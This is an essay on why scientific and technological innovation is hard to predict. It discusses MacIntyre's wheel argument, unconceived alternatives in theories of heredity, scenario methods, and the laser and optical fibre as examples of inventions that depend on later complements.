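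Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, but a predictor inside it could not always do so. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to a computer so that the lamp goes on if the computer prints "off" and goes off if it prints "on". Any prediction the computer prints about the lamp will be wrong, although every component obeys strict laws. A person who wrote a prediction on paper and kept it away from the wiring could be right. Publishing a prediction about research can have a similar but milder effect, since a description of next year's discovery may lead a reader to make it this year.

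These results limit complete or guaranteed self-prediction. A computer can still estimate that it will finish sorting a file in ten minutes, and a research group can estimate that it will have results by June. These estimates are possible because they leave out nearly everything about the future state of the computer or the group.

### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre's version is about concepts. In *After Virtue* (1981), he retold Popper's example of two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. As the first struggles to find words for a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, he realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it himself.

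MacIntyre's conclusion concerns radical conceptual innovation, meaning innovation that consists mainly in forming a concept nobody had before. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. To predict an innovation, a forecaster must say what it is.
2. To say what a radical conceptual innovation is, the forecaster needs the new concept.
3. Anyone who has the new concept has already made the innovation.
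4. So nobody can predict a radical conceptual innovation while it is still in the future.

The wheel is a poor example of an innovation that someone can make just by having the concept. The archaeologist David Anthony, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Did It Take So Long To Invent the Wheel?*, calls the wheel-and-axle concept a "stroke of brilliance" but thinks carpentry caused the delay. The ends of the axle and the holes in the wheels had to be smooth, round and closely matched, which took metal tools. Cast copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC, and the wheel appeared around 3500 BC. A Stone Age speaker who described a wheel would have done so thousands of years before anyone could build one, so "Someone will build this one day" would have been a real prediction, and a true one. Similarly, Diffie and Hellman's readers could have predicted that somebody would find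 a practical public-key system.

The argument works better for theoretical physics. In *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, the philosopher Veli Virmajoki imagines someone in 1901 predicting that physicists will formulate the general theory of relativity. To specify the theory in enough detail, this person would have to know Einstein's field equations already, so nobody would need to formulate them later.

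It is also hard to say which innovations are radical. MacIntyre considered the objection that people had imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He replied that anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas, so the concept was new but not radically new. But someone who had watched a log roll downhill and dragged a load on a sledge might combine those ideas too, in which case the wheel would not be radical either. Unless there is a test for radical concepts that does not depend on whether anyone predicted them, defenders of the argument can dismiss every successful prediction as a mere combination.

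MacIntyre's second argument came from mathematics. Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a sufficiently rich system, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could predict which currently unsettled formulas mathematicians would settle within ten years, even if it had to identify only some of them. This doesn't follow, because Church's result rules out only a procedure that works for every formula. For example, mathematicians have reliable tests for whether a number is prime. Given a fifty-digit number that nobody has tested, a forecaster can be confident that mathematicians could settle the question within ten years if anyone cared to, without knowing the answer.

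MacIntyre acknowledged that he had not proved that human affairs would stay unpredictable, but wrote that he could not make sense of the opposite proposal. He also thought that computers able to simulate a wide range of human behaviour would, for the same reasons, be no better than people at predicting radical conceptual innovation.

In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that social scientists were bound to fail at scientific explanation because their subject matter wasn't predictable enough. His critics objected to how much he had based on unpredictability. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected his position, which she took to mean that there could never be any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but thought it didn't need the appeal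 to unpredictability. Taylor held that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves are part of what those events are.

### Prediction by content and by function

The weakest premise in MacIntyre's argument is that a forecaster must say what an innovation is. Virmajoki's imaginary physicist of 1901 makes a prediction by content, stating the new idea itself. A forecaster can instead make a prediction by function, stating what the innovation will do without saying how.

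"Someone will find a way to store a sound" is a prediction by function that anyone could have made in 1850. Edison's phonograph of 1877 stored sound as dents in tinfoil, and later engineers stored it as magnetism on tape and as numbers on discs. A forecaster in 1850 would have needed none of these ideas, only an understanding of what a sound is and the ability to imagine hearing the same one again later. The prediction is also easy to check. Mises Wire mentions a real case in which people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

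The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that social scientists often had to settle for what he called "pattern predictions", the subject of a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017). For example, we can accurately describe how people walking across a field will form a footpath, but we usually can't predict exactly where it will run.

A forecaster can be much surer of a function than of any particular way to achieve it. Suppose there are ten possible ways to store a sound, each with a 20% chance of working, and that these chances are independent. Any given method will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is

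$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

In practice the forecaster can't list every method, because some will be unconceived alternatives, serious options that nobody in the period has thought of. But these can only raise the probability that somebody will achieve the function. A prediction that also names the method is more informative but less likely to be true.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who is as firm as Popper about the limits of foresight, treats this trade-off as a general principle. For example, we can be almost certain that a tree is between 15 and 35 feet tall but much less sure that it is 25. He sees no inherent difficulty in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, but says they can't know its details beforehand, because they could then make the discovery at once.

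Popper and MacIntyre have given good reasons to think that people who lack a radically new concept can't predict its content in detail. Their arguments leave open whether people can predict that someone will solve a given problem, roughly when, or how fast a field will move. MacIntyre thought scholars could explain how often some types of discovery occur in a given period. We need evidence, such as how reliable trend extrapolation has been, to tell whether anyone can predict these things well.

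Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* calls predicting future innovations in goods and services "fundamentally impossible". This is too strong as a claim about every innovation, because Ogburn's committee correctly expected the spread of air conditioning and television, which already existed in some form.

Prediction by function also has limits, because people may lack the concept of the function too. Rescher points out that ancient scientists did not know the half-life of californium and would not have understood it if told. They also couldn't have predicted that anyone would measure it. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* reports another of his examples, that the Romans could not predict how electronic computers would affect society because they had never thought of them. This seems right about the social effects, but a Roman who used an abacus could have imagined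 a device that did sums by itself. A Roman general could have wished for a way to exchange secret letters with someone he had never met, which is roughly what public-key cryptography provides.

Understanding what an invention would do does not make a prediction about it true, as the 1964 panels showed with weather control. People can also wrongly dismiss a clear prediction. When the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, answered that it was "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Soddy could describe what the bombs would do without knowing about nuclear fission, and Millikan understood him well enough to disagree.

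Rescher also holds that more important innovations are less predictable, partly because he counts unpredictability as part of what makes an innovation important. But everyone could still come to depend on an innovation even if they had all predicted it.

### When the forecaster has the concept but not the evidence

The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro made a similar argument in 1973 that applies even when a forecaster has all the necessary concepts. Virmajoki reconstructs it in *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?*. Suppose a theory $T$ implies that scientists will discover some fact $D$. If they don't yet believe $D$, they don't have enough justification to believe $T$, and so to predict $D$. Once they discover $D$, they may have good reason to believe $T$, but by then it's too late to predict $D$.

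This works only if $D$ is needed to justify $T$, and often it isn't. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a particular amount, and Arthur Eddington's expedition confirmed this in 1919. Einstein already had reason to trust the theory because it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades.

The argument also treats justification as all or nothing. If $T$ implies $D$, then $D$ must be at least as probable as $T$:

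$$P(D) \geq P(T).$$

A physicist who gives the theory a 60% chance on the existing evidence should therefore give the discovery at least 60%. She can't be certain, but a forecast doesn't require certainty. Finocchiaro's argument is strongest for a new theory whose only possible support is the discovery it predicts. Similarly, MacIntyre accepted that Jules Verne had foretold submarines but denied that this was a rationally grounded prediction.

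### Virmajoki's objections

In *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), Virmajoki makes three objections to all these arguments. One is that they depend on the assumption that science will change radically. If today's theories are secure, today's concepts are a safe basis for judging future research. He points out that people who call the future unpredictable are themselves making a prediction about it, though he doesn't claim that today's theories are secure. This is fair, but the history of physics makes it reasonable to expect some radical change. It is less clear how many important innovations are radical, since most of those on Ogburn's list were not.

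He also denies that the exact results of research are the most important thing to know about its future. Governments pay for expensive fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion will ever be commercially useful, but they can still estimate that the experiments are good enough to answer that question. This is his most useful objection, because it describes something that funders need to predict and sometimes can.

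His last objection is that predicting particular events is the wrong goal. He would rather have researchers construct scenarios, which describe possible futures and how the world might reach them. One of his examples is the Future Circular Collider, a proposed particle accelerator. Governments may or may not build it. If they do, physicists may find new particles or nothing, and even finding nothing could help lead to a revolution in physics. Such scenarios can help people prepare, but a government with one budget still has to decide how likely each of them is. And since physicists write the scenarios with the concepts they have now, the scenarios will also leave out any radically new idea.

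It may still be possible to forecast where surprises are more likely. Virmajoki cites work by Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy, who argue that unexpected results are more common when researchers control conditions less tightly, study more varied objects with more varied methods, and do not all work under one dominant theory. If this is right, a funder could predict which of two programmes will produce more surprises without being able to predict what any of them will be.

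### Which research is worth pursuing?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that nobody can know in advance whether a research project will be worth the effort. He wrote that demanding a guarantee of performance before starting is "putting the cart before the horse", because only doing the research can provide one.

Jamie Shaw, whose 2022 discussion Virmajoki quotes, draws a deeper problem from Feyerabend's argument. People judge a proposal by the theories and standards they currently accept, which successful research may overturn. Galileo's work fitted badly with the accepted knowledge of his time, so a committee applying that knowledge might well have rejected it. The right standards would be the ones that emerge from the research, so people could judge only in retrospect whether it was worth pursuing. But Shaw himself thinks some aspects of science are predictable in some contexts.

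Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, argues that Feyerabend's dilemma is only apparent. He distinguishes a project's expected value before anyone pursues it from its value once the results are in. Like poker players and investment bankers, scientists have to decide under uncertainty. A project that fails may still have been worth trying on the evidence available at the start.

It is hard to say what makes one bet better than another. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems, but that it is always rational to pursue the one solving new problems fastest. For example, in the early nineteenth century John Dalton's atomic theory had serious difficulties, while its established rival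 explained many chemical reactions. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which gave chemists a productive programme of working out relative atomic weights.

Fischer points out that a brand-new theory has no rate of progress, so the first scientist can't use Laudan's rule to decide whether to work on it. The rule also relies on the recent rate continuing, and its result depends on the period one chooses. Particle physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and then searched for further new particles for more than a decade without conclusive findings. Their field looks slow if one measures from 2013, but very successful if one includes the twentieth century.

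Other philosophers have looked for signs of promise that don't depend on a track record. Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility from its untested fertility, meaning its potential to open up new work, but did not explain how to detect this potential. In 1992, Laurie Anne Whitt argued that an analogy can make a theory promising if scientists understand the familiar side well, can state precisely how the two sides correspond, and have not yet worked out all its implications. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system met these conditions, because physicists knew a great deal about planetary motion and could use the comparison to decide what to investigate next. Whitt also counted experimental strategies as a sign of promise, but Fischer thinks she left this part underdeveloped. He adds that an experiment is more worth pursuing if it will give a clear signal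 and has a simple design.

These criteria give a scientist a better guide than hope, but they apply only to ideas that somebody has already had. It is also unclear how well they work, because philosophers chose Dalton and Rutherford as examples knowing how their theories turned out. A fair test would include theories from Dalton's time that failed.

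## Why do people of one period not think of a later period's methods?

MacIntyre's argument about the wheel explains why nobody can describe a radically new concept before forming it, but not why people sometimes take decades to form one after they have much of the evidence. The philosopher Kyle Stanford studied such delays in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), using theories of heredity as his main case.

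### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Charles Darwin's theory of evolution relied on inheritance, but when he wrote *On the Origin of Species* he could not explain how inheritance worked, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. In 1868 he published an explanation, which he called pangenesis. As Novick and Scholl describe it in *Presume It Not*, Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive cells, which carry them to the offspring, where they direct growth.

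The theory offered explanations for many facts. A child resembles its parents because it grows from their gemmules. An animal can regrow a lost limb because the right gemmules gather at the wound, and a trait can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant. Darwin also believed that offspring inherit changes their parents acquired during life, and pangenesis could explain this because a changed organ would release changed gemmules.

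In Darwin's theory, a mother's hands help to cause her child's hands. In modern genetics, the hands are similar because mother and child carry copies of the same genetic material, and the mother's hands contribute nothing. Stanford argues that Darwin never grasped this kind of explanation as a serious rival to his own.

Darwin missed the idea even when his cousin Francis Galton sent him a version of it. In 1875 Galton proposed that a newly fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary "germs", which he called the stirp. Some germs develop into the body and lose nearly all their influence on later generations. The rest stay dormant and pass to the offspring unmodified. In his reply, *To Francis Galton*, Darwin called the essay "excessively difficult to understand" and could only guess where the two differed. He asked where Galton placed the "innumerable gemmules" in an animal's sperm, which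 put the problem back into the terms of his own theory. He also complained, probably fairly, that Galton had left many terms undefined. In *Life of Francis Galton*, Pearson argued that Galton failed to get credit for the idea because of this terminology and because he was not a professional biologist.

Galton also failed to think of some alternatives, according to Ruhmkorff's summary of Stanford's case in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011). He assumed that each hereditary unit takes effect automatically, whatever other units are present, and that the hereditary material itself turns into the organs. August Weismann, writing later in the century, could not conceive of a specialised cell, such as a muscle cell, holding a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. He thought the body had to share the material out among its cells as they divided.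 Biologists now know that most cells carry the full set and use different parts of it.

All three men compared the explanations they could think of and believed the best one. This reasoning by elimination works only if the list includes every serious candidate. The physicist Pierre Duhem had worried about this long before Stanford, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou, 2022, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*). Stanford argues from history that scientists in virtually every field could think of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence, and that their successors found radically different ones that would have fitted the same evidence equally well. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived alternatives too.

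Darwin's letter fits this argument less well than it first appears to. He told Galton that he had received new cases, probably of injuries that parents had passed on to their young, and now had "not a shadow of doubt". On the evidence as Darwin saw it, Galton's theory was not as good as his own. Darwin was wrong about the injuries, but that is a different mistake from failing to imagine a rival theory. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* asks what it means to say that scientists failed to conceive a relevant theory, and the question applies to Darwin because he had Galton's proofs.

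Novick and Scholl add that other biologists didn't believe in pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that it tied together many facts, but he objected that "all its elements are inferences". The botanist Federico Delpino wanted independent evidence that gemmules existed and could multiply. Darwin's colleagues were more skeptical than he was, but doubting gemmules didn't help anyone work out what to replace them with. Likewise, a forecaster can know that something is missing from the list and still not know what it is.

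### Can a community think of what its members miss?

The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who reviewed Stanford's book, objected that he had shown only the limits of three individuals, Darwin, Galton and Weismann. A community can notice things that none of its members would notice alone. Other scientists soon found the alternatives these three had missed, and science now has many more people in much closer contact.

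Ruhmkorff agrees, and he also thinks Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford chose a series of theories about the same phenomena, so at most one of them can be right by today's standards. Showing that people are bad at thinking of alternative theories doesn't show that any remain to be found.

Suppose that only four serious theories of some phenomenon are possible, and scientists think of one per generation, ending with the true one. Each of the first three generations misses a better theory, but the fourth does not. If there were four hundred possible theories instead, a historian in the fourth generation would see the same three failures. Past failures are therefore compatible with the list being nearly complete, and if serious alternatives are scarce, each failure leaves fewer to find.

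Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, accepts that modern scientific communities are bigger and better organised, but he argues that they are worse at producing radical ideas. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists were amateurs living on private money who could pursue whatever they liked. Professional scientists need their colleagues' approval to get jobs and grants. Stanford also cites Kevin Zollman's models, in which idealised communities that share information more freely agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a worse theory. These are reasons to expect conservatism, but they don't show how many new ideas scientists had per head in 1850 compared with today, which would be hard to measure.

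This dispute is about whether we should believe current theories, whereas forecasters want to know what researchers will be doing later. Ruhmkorff describes the community as correcting its oversights "in short order, historically speaking". Twenty-five years may be short in the history of science, but it is the full span of many forecasts. A forecaster in 1875 could not have predicted what biologists would be doing in 1905 just from knowing that somebody would think of it by then.

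Ruhmkorff's point about scarcity also seems weaker for methods than for theories. There may be only one true account of how heredity works, and biologists may be close to it, but there are many ways to read a gene or store a sound, and people can keep finding better ones after the underlying science has settled.

How much probability should someone leave for ideas that nobody has had? A later paper by Ruhmkorff, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, gives a simple model. Let $H_b$ be the best theory anyone has conceived and $H_c$ the "catchall", the claim that every conceived theory is false. If evidence rules out all the other conceived theories without counting against the catchall, the best theory's probability becomes

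$$\frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_b)+P(H_c)}.$$

If the best theory and the catchall (the possibility that the true theory is one nobody has stated) start out equally probable, at 20% each for example, the best theory ends at 50% once scientists have eliminated all its stated rivals, however many there were. Evidence against the catchall is hard to get because scientists cannot test predictions from a theory that nobody has stated. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that to say how well the catchall fits the evidence, "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science".

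According to the paper, such evidence might eventually build up. If a theory survived for generations while well-funded researchers tried hard to find alternatives, people could reasonably conclude that few were left to find, though the scientists who proposed the theory would not live to see this.

### Causes of the failure

Salmon's remark appears in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, a paper by the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom. Rowbottom argues that scientists also fail to conceive of observations, models, predictions, explanations, methods, instruments, experiments and values. These gaps affect one another. Scientists judge theories by the available evidence, which depends on the experiments they have thought of, and those depend on the instruments and methods they know. His examples, and some from other writers, suggest several reasons why people don't think of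 a later period's methods.

People of one period sometimes lack the concepts that a later method depends on. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) argues that it makes no sense to accuse Newton's contemporaries of failing to think of special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Newton had assumed one absolute space, while Einstein took for granted many equally good viewpoints, all moving steadily relative to one another. Physicists worked this idea out only in the 1880s, using mathematics of their own century. Einstein also drew on Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of light in flowing water, and on the view of David Hume and Ernst Mach that scientific concepts must be grounded in experience. The paper calls a theory "inconceivable" when the background knowledge of the time rules it out. That word is too strong, because missing background makes an idea very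 unlikely but not impossible. The paper partly concedes this in a footnote about Aristarchus, who proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes round the Sun, although he had neither the mechanics nor the data to support it.

A missing instrument can also hold people back. In 1798, seventy-one years after Newton's death, Henry Cavendish measured the density of the Earth with a torsion balance, which detects a tiny force by the twist it gives to a hanging wire. Instruments affect what people can think of as well as what they can test. In 1911 the geneticist Arend Hagedoorn could show by crossing rabbits that separate inherited factors caused coat colour and hair length, but he had no way to find these factors in the reproductive cells. Even in 1952, when biologists were debating whether genes consisted of DNA or protein, Daniel Mazia warned that they knew too little about the chemistry of the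 nucleus and were "scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives".

Having the idea early doesn't help much if the equipment doesn't exist yet. In 1960 the physicist Leonard Schiff proposed testing general relativity with a gyroscope in a satellite. NASA launched Gravity Probe B more than forty years later, and its final results appeared in 2011.

People are also unlikely to invent a solution to a problem they have never faced. Public-key cryptography, for example, met a need that arose only with computer networks. People can also overlook a problem because they think somebody has already solved it. Rowbottom quotes the oceanographer David Cartwright on Newton's theory of the tides, which explained so much that British scientists of the eighteenth century saw little point in studying the tides further. The theory left out features of real oceans that nobody had thought of and that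 researchers found much later, such as Kelvin waves, which travel along coastlines.

Standards for a good answer change as well. Medieval astronomers argued about whether to use the equant or the Tusi couple. The equant, a device from Ptolemy's astronomy, let a planet move unevenly around its circle, while the Tusi couple produced back-and-forth motion from two steadily turning circles. Reasonable people could disagree about which was more elegant, and someone content with equants would have had little reason to look for an alternative.

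The blind trial, in which patients don't know whether they are getting the real treatment, may be another case of changed standards. A Roman doctor could have run one with a blindfold, but the first recorded example dates from the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated "animal magnetism", a supposed healing force. Rowbottom uses this to show that good experiments take ingenuity. I expect changing standards matter at least as much, because a doctor who trusts what patients report has no reason to hide from them which treatment they are getting.

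People also tend to reuse familiar parts when they imagine something new. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published experiments in which college students drew and described an imaginary animal living on another planet. They were free to invent anything, but most of their creatures had matching left and right sides, limbs, and familiar sense organs such as eyes. When Ward told students that the animal had feathers, they tended to add wings and beaks.

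Some of this may be good judgement, since an animal that moves about would probably benefit from eyes and legs on any planet. The students were also doing a short exercise, whereas researchers spend years on a problem. But Darwin may have done something similar over a much longer period. According to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010), he formulated his theory of pangenesis in the 1840s using the physiology of that decade, and it no longer fitted the newer science of cells when he published it in 1868.

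The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided bad predictions into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a "failure of nerve", forecasters have the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that known materials and forces could not produce a practical flying machine. In a "failure of imagination", forecasters reason well from the known facts but don't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify elements from the lines they produce in a spectrum of light.

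Newcomb failed to see the promise of an existing idea, while Comte failed to conceive of a method. It is slightly unfair to say that Comte lacked imagination, because a more inventive philosopher would still have needed somebody to do the laboratory work. His mistake was to claim that no one would ever find a method.

Clarke also listed inventions that people had long expected, such as flying machines, submarines and robots, and others that surprised them, such as X-rays, nuclear energy and sound recording. The expected ones mostly do something that birds, fish or people already do, as Ward's results would suggest. The list is not entirely reliable, since Cyrano de Bergerac described a talking book in the seventeenth century. A good theory can help people foresee more than familiar examples do. Science News gives the case of James Clerk Maxwell, who used his equations to predict radio waves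 a couple of decades before their discovery.

### Explaining a language model in 1900

These causes usually act together. Suppose somebody in 1900 tells a good mathematician to "train a neural network by gradient descent to predict the next word", which is roughly how engineers begin building a modern language model. She would recognise most of the words, but she wouldn't understand the instruction until she had learned about the ten things below, roughly in this order. "Another field" means that specialists outside mathematics had the idea.

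| What she would need to know about | 1900 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, which show how a result changes as each of many numbers changes | Existed | Existed |
| Gradient descent, which lowers a quantity by repeated small steps downhill | Existed | Existed |
| Fitting a formula to data by making its errors small | Existed | Existed |
| Writing words as numbers | Another field (telegraphy) | Another field |
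| The brain as a network of separate cells | Another field (anatomy) | Another field |
| An artificial neuron, a simple mathematical unit that combines signals | Did not exist | Another field (biophysics) |
| The probability of each possible next word, given the words before it | Did not exist | Another field (communication engineering) |
| A working general-purpose computer | Did not exist | Existed |
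| A network of artificial neurons that adjusts its connections to reduce its errors | Did not exist | Did not exist |
| An enormous collection of text that a machine can read | Did not exist | Did not exist |

For a researcher in the 1890s trying to imagine a neural language model, the mathematics would be the easiest part. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had described gradient descent in 1847, and astronomers had been fitting formulas to observations since the start of the century. Telegraph customers used code books that assigned numbers to words, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal had recently shown that the brain consists of separate cells. But she would have had no reason to combine ideas from telegraph codes, anatomy and a method for solving equations.

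Half the items on the list did not yet exist. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose calculating machine in the 1830s but never finished building it. She might have understood a patient explanation of a small network but seen no point in it, because without such a machine people would have had to do all the arithmetic by hand.

By 1950, several of the things needed to build a language model already existed. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical model of neurons in 1943. In 1948, Claude Shannon had generated strings of English-like text by choosing each word according to how often it followed the one before. Electronic computers were running. After a few afternoons of explanation, a mathematician of 1950 could have understood the instruction to train a neural network to predict the next word, but she might reasonably have asked what it was for. Shannon was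 studying how efficiently people could transmit messages, and guessing the next word did not look like a way to build a machine that could answer questions.

The count of ten is somewhat arbitrary, since one could split or merge the items. Hindsight also makes the list look much easier to assemble than it was. In 1950 the eight available ideas were among many thousands of others, and nothing showed that they belonged together. Vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, may offer a less biased way to study such gaps.

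### The limits of scenarios

Professional futurists often write scenarios, and usually assume they can imagine a wide range of possibilities if they try hard enough. Virmajoki (2022) challenges this assumption in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*.

A popular way to practise forecasting is to ask how history might have gone differently. The historian Niall Ferguson proposed counting an alternative as plausible only if people at the time considered it. Virmajoki points out that some late nineteenth-century physicists thought fundamental change in physics was impossible and expected only gradual improvement. A scenario writer who relied on them would have left out relativity and quantum mechanics.

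Dropping Ferguson's rule doesn't remove the difficulty. The philosopher Luca Tambolo noticed that when historians imagine a different past for science, their plausible stories tend to lead to the science we have now, because they judge each step using knowledge from present science. For example, if Robert Millikan had not measured the charge of the electron, someone else would presumably have measured identical electrons and got the same answer. Virmajoki argues that present science limits the futures people imagine in the same way, because they judge alternative pasts and futures using the same beliefs about what can vary.

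Even someone who imagines a real alternative may be unable to convince others that it is possible. In the debate over whether science had to develop as it did, some philosophers require anyone who says it did not to produce a working alternative. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics makes the same predictions as the standard one but describes the world very differently. A sceptic can still reply that physicists will eventually settle on one of them. Léna Soler, whose work Virmajoki discusses, adds that scientific institutions rarely fund competing approaches, so there are few alternatives to show. A forecaster faces a similar demand, because the surest way to prove that a future method is possible is to invent it.

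As Virmajoki concludes, scenarios will still leave out concepts that nobody has. But many useful ideas are missing from only one field. At a scenario workshop in 1900, a mathematician, an anatomist and a telegraph engineer could together have covered the first five rows of the table. They could not have supplied the other five by discussion alone, though they might have described a machine that answers letters without saying how it would work. There is some evidence that such abstraction helps. In later work, Ward and his colleagues found that people invented more original creatures when they thought about general requirements for survival than when they started from particular animals on Earth.

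Virmajoki wants researchers to map the limits of what scientists can conceive, field by field, and to look for the causes of those limits. He suggests taking a past failure and asking whether present conditions could cause the same failure in a different way. For example, nineteenth-century scientists may have missed alternatives because they were few in number, while modern scientists may miss them because their incentives favor conservative work.

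Such a map would be easiest to draw for instruments, because researchers usually know what they want to measure but can't. It would be much harder to draw for concepts. The mathematician of 1900 could have named plenty of calculations too long to do by hand, but she would not have known that she lacked the concept of an artificial neuron.

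## Why does an idea's value depend on inventions that come later?

Gradient descent existed for about a century before anyone had a computer or an artificial neuron to use it with. In training neural networks, the computer and the neuron are complements of gradient descent, meaning innovations without which it has little value. A mathematician in 1900 could have fully understood gradient descent and still misjudged its importance, because that depended on inventions that did not yet exist.

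The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, thought most new technologies were in this position. He granted that most attempts at innovation fail, but he was more interested in those that work. An earlier economist, Joseph Schumpeter, had written as if the first commercial success settled the big uncertainties and left imitators with an easy job. Rosenberg argued that even people with a working device in front of them usually can't tell what it will be worth.

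One reason is that new devices start out primitive. In 1949 Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. His view was sensible if computers were going to stay like ENIAC, which was over 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at once. Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences decided that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

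People also tend to see a new device as a supplement to an old one. In the 1830s, people expected railways to bring traffic to the canals. Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a way to send private messages where nobody could run a wire, such as to ships. David Sarnoff, who later headed the radio company RCA, pictured it bringing music and news into every home.

Rosenberg admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and he deliberately chose many of the century's most important innovations, so his cases can't show how often people misjudge a working invention.

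### The laser and the optical fibre

Rosenberg's main example was the laser. When atoms have absorbed extra energy, light passing through them can make them release more light of the same wavelength. Albert Einstein worked out this effect in 1916. Theodore Maiman, at the Hughes Research Laboratory in California, made the first laser on 16 May 1960 by shining a flash lamp on a ruby rod with silvered surfaces.

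In *The first laser*, the physicist Charles Townes recalled how people received the laser. He and Arthur Schawlow had already published the theory when *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's report. One of the journal's editors later explained that the report had looked like more of the same work on ruby. Newspapers wrote about death rays. Many people told Townes, partly as a joke, that the laser was "a solution looking for a problem". Hecht's *How the Laser Found Problems to Solve* credits that line to the Hughes scientist Irnee D'Haenens.

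Townes expected the laser to be useful. In the Academy of Achievement's *Charles H. Townes, Ph.D*, he said that he first thought of communications and radar, because he knew those fields, and that he was most excited about using it to study atoms and molecules. He did not think of surgery, and when he and a doctor wrote a paper about the laser's possible medical uses soon after its invention, they left out the repair of detached retinas, which became one of its first important uses. Townes explained in the Nobel Prize interview *Charles H. Townes* that he had never heard of a detached retina and the doctor hadn't mentioned it.

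He was right about communications, but the patent department at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser. According to Townes, the department's reason was that light waves had never mattered to communications. Rosenberg points out that the lawyers could have seen the laser's importance for telephones only if they had known something about optical fibres and how the two might work together.

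Optical fibres did exist in 1960. Doctors used bundles of them to look inside the body, but the glass absorbed too much light for anything longer. Engineers measure this loss in decibels per kilometre. If a fibre loses $a$ decibels per kilometre, the share of the light left after $L$ kilometres is

$$10^{-aL/10}.$$

According to Physics Today's *2009 Nobel Prize in Physics honors developments in information technology* (2009), the fibres of the day lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre, which left a tenth of the light after 10 metres. Charles Kao, an engineer at Standard Telecommunications Laboratories in England, worked out that a fibre for telephone use must lose no more than 20 decibels per kilometre, which leaves 1% of the light after one kilometre. In 1966 he and George Hockham reported that metal impurities caused most of the loss, and that the unavoidable part was only a few decibels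 per kilometre. In 1970 Robert Maurer's team at Corning Glass Works announced a fibre that lost 16 decibels per kilometre.

The laser had to change too. Optical-fibre systems use small, cheap semiconductor lasers rather than ruby rods. Robert Hall's group at General Electric first got a semiconductor laser working in 1962. Rosenberg reports that the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million.

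Low-loss fibre came from a deliberate search. Telephone companies already wanted more capacity, and the laser led them to put more effort into guiding light. Rosenberg considers this typical, since an invention often creates demand for whatever would make it more useful. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict that people will search for a complement, but it is harder to predict how long the search will take. Cheap electricity in the 1880s led almost at once to an electrochemical industry, but electric power did not bring large productivity gains to American factories until the 1920s.

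By 1966, Kao and Hockham's figures supported the prediction that light would carry telephone calls if somebody could make pure enough glass. Many experts still didn't act on it. The losses in glass had discouraged other researchers so much that they were working on hollow tubes fitted with lenses. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that does not discuss fibre optics.

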